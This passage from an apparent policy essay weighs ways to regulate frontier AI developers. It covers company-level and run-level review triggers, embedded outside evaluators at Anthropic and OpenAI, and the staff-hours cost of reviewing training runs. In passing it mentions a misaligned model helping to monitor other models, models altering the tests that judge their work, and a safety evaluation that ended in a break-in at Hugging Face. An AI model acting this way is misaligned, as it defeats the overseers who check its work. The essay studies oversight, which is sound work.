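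The four designs in the second column give the same answer in every row because they use the facts of the run. The classifier's answer should also be the same in the end, but that depends on asking the right questions. Splitting the run in three wouldn't help the team even if it removed the terminal, because the lineage record would add up the compute across all three parts.

### Reviewing the company

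All these designs require somebody to decide, for each training run, what deserves attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan would make most of those decisions unnecessary by regulating large developers instead of individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could then apply to everything the company does, including how it guards its research secrets and vets its staff.

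A covered company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This duty would apply whether the company described the result as a new model, a change to an old one or a new form of training, so its legal obligations wouldn't depend on where one model ends and another begins.

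This design removes more of the incentive to relabel than any run-by-run design. Model M's developer couldn't escape the law by renaming a run, because the law would cover the company whatever its runs were called. The developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms.

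A company-level trigger also avoids discouraging developers from looking for dangerous capabilities. If duties begin when a developer finds one, it has a reason not to look, whereas a company covered because of its budget stays covered whatever it finds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't belong to any particular run. A thief might steal an algorithm that lets a rival train powerful models, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that oversees its safety rules. A misaligned model might be helping to monitor the company's other models. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failed process can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions don't usually make a medicine riskier after it has shipped.

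The scheme is weak in a case like Model M's because the duty to disclose decisions between reports still depends on the words "major" and "substantial". If the developer sincerely considered its RL run routine and reported every six months, a ten-week run could start and finish before anyone outside heard of it. Outsiders would eventually learn of the run, which a description-based trigger doesn't guarantee, but too late to change how the developer did it.

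Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that company-level rules will miss small developers. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a spending threshold won't cover the companies that train them. They admit they don't have a very good answer, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

#### Company-level duties so far

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. If Model M were its developer's largest model, the RL run itself would bring the company under the act, so even these company-level duties would depend on how someone counts that run.

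Illinois will add annual audits from 2028 under SB 315. Each audit can check a whole year of classifications, provided the company has kept a record of its reasons for them. It will be harder to judge whether the company's rules were good enough. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, points out that no American law yet requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

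There are also proposals for a permanent supervisor. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a federal regulator. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same model. If such a body could ask questions at any time, it wouldn't need to wait for a company to announce a new model.

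Anthropic's periodic risk reports are the nearest thing to this that a developer has set up for itself. For the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the February 2026 report, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how staff use its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

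An ordinary review before release gives much less. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and tested the model on five tasks. METR said the evaluation was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. A model can therefore be independently evaluated without any outsider checking whether the developer classified it correctly.

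Deep access has a drawback for everyone else, because the reviewers see things they can't repeat. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by ETV Bharat, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the company's faster progress would show others how to speed up too.

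### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same level of access as an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In principle, an embedded evaluator could notice Model M's run in a meeting or a list of jobs and start asking about it without waiting for a trigger.

Anthropic first named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

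The right to publish caused more trouble. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

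Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists what they still can't see, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Newer partners get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

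Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR may publish on the company's practices as well as its models. METR could therefore publish on whether Anthropic classifies its training runs correctly, if it chooses to examine that.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. Apollo's six-person team will work inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve team members and choose which staff they speak to. The assessments are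 pilots, and OpenAI plans more, but so far no outsider is assigned to find misclassified runs.

#### Who chooses the runs

One objection is that even reviewers inside a company can't examine everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, and "something goes unreviewed".

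The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports him. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Suppose a company has six evaluators who each work 1,600 hours a year, and a full review takes 100 hours. They can complete at most 96 reviews a year. If the company has 1,000 training runs a year and ten of them deserve a review, evaluators who chose runs at random would review about one of those ten.

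The objection is correct that embedded evaluators need some way of sorting runs, so company-level review does not make triggers unnecessary. But it matters a great deal who does the sorting. METR can set its own priorities within the one large RL run it is assessing at OpenAI, but under the same terms it could not review Model M's run if the developer had a larger one under way. An evaluator with the full list of jobs and their configurations could apply a function-based trigger, sample the remaining runs, and change the method after finding a mistake. A wrong label would then delay the discovery of a run without ruling it out.

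### What the extra reviews cost

The rest of this calculation also uses invented numbers. Of the 1,000 runs, ten still deserve a review. A description-based trigger flags 20 runs, and reviewers find six of the ten. A function-based trigger flags 120, and reviewers find nine. The developer therefore does 100 extra reviews to find three more runs that deserve one, or about 33 extra reviews for each.

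At 100 hours each, 100 reviews would take 10,000 hours, most of them spent on coding agents that use terminals in ordinary ways. That time would be well spent if, without review, one of the three runs would have led to another Hugging Face incident, and wasted if all three would have been harmless.

A short screening before the full review can reduce the number of full reviews. Suppose a reviewer spends two hours on each flagged run, reading its configuration and checking whether the model can alter the tests that judge its work, whether its network connection reaches real systems, and whether the developer has already approved a nearly identical run. If the screening wrongly dismisses one of the nine runs that deserve a review and passes a fifth of the 111 harmless ones on to full review, the developer does 30 full reviews.

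| Design | Screenings | Full reviews | Hours | Runs found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description-based trigger | 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Function-based trigger | 0 | 120 | 12,000 | 9 |
| Function-based trigger, then screening | 120 | 30 | 3,240 | 8 |
| Screening of every run | 1,000 | 207 | 22,700 | 9 |

The screened version takes 1,240 more hours than the description-based trigger and finds two more runs, which is 620 hours per extra run found. Without screening, finding each extra run takes about 3,300 hours. Six embedded evaluators could do the screened version in about a third of their working time.

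The last row shows the problem with dropping the trigger and screening every run. There are so many harmless runs that sending on even a fifth of them overwhelms the reviewers. In practice, the 880 unflagged runs would be easier to dismiss, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a moderately accurate screen works much better on runs that a trigger has already selected.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company policies, works on the same principle. It sets points during development and deployment at which a company does either lighter-touch or full evaluations.

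If teams learned which words cause a delay and redescribed two of the six runs to avoid them, the description-based trigger would find only four. It would also seem slightly less burdensome that year, because it had flagged fewer runs.

A developer that wants to keep its description-based trigger could add a small audit instead. That trigger leaves 980 runs unreviewed, including four that should have been reviewed. If auditors check 50 of the 980 at random, they have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the four. If they draw the 50 from the 100 runs that only the function-based trigger would flag, the chance is about 88% (assuming that the function-based trigger flags everything the description-based one does). At two hours each, the audits would take 100 hours a year. They happen after the run, so they can't prevent harm, but a developer that found a missed run would learn that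 its labels were failing.

### Who bears the burden

Critics of broad triggers can fairly object that counting staff hours ignores the largest burden, waiting. If a full review holds up a run for two weeks, 100 extra reviews add 200 weeks of delay across the company's teams. Researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment, so some of those delays would follow one another. Screening also reduces the delay, because 90 of the 120 flagged runs could continue the same day.

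The cost of a review matters less to a frontier developer than to a small team. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, a full review costs $15,000. Model M's RL run would cost about $21 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, more than a thousand times as much as the review. For a team doing a $5,000 fine-tune, the same review costs three times as much as the training.

Small developers have the strongest complaint. If a company with ten employees does 30 runs a year, half of them with coding agents, a trigger based on code execution would flag 15. Full reviews of those runs would take 1,500 hours, nearly all of one employee's time for the year. Such a company also has nobody outside the team to act as the classifier. Caputo (2025) explains that rules based on pretraining compute kept the burden on the large companies that can best bear it, but warns that this may not last if progress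 comes to depend less on pretraining.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would exempt small companies altogether, which would also save regulators' time, a resource they consider scarcer than money. A less drastic option is to ask less of small developers at the start. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the forefront, begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. The ten-person company could spend two hours screening each flagged run, or 30 hours a year, and do a full review only when the answers are worrying. It would still have to know which runs to flag, but a short list of facts about tools and network access is easier to apply than a definition of "frontier".

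Safety research is harder to handle, because researchers often have to create the behaviour they want to study. The experiments on emergent misalignment trained models on insecure code, and research on hidden reasoning deliberately rewards models for how their thoughts look. A function-based trigger would flag these experiments almost every time, while a team making an ordinary chatbot friendlier might never face a review. If each experiment waited two weeks, researchers would probably do fewer of them, and developers would know less about the dangers reviews are supposed to find.

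Exempting safety research by name would have exempted the test that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, because it was a safety evaluation. A developer could instead exempt experiments on small models in sealed environments, as long as nobody uses the resulting weights or outputs to train anything else. That would cover many academic experiments, but not tests of the most capable models with their safeguards off. Those tests are useful partly because they are dangerous, and a two-week wait for them seems reasonable.
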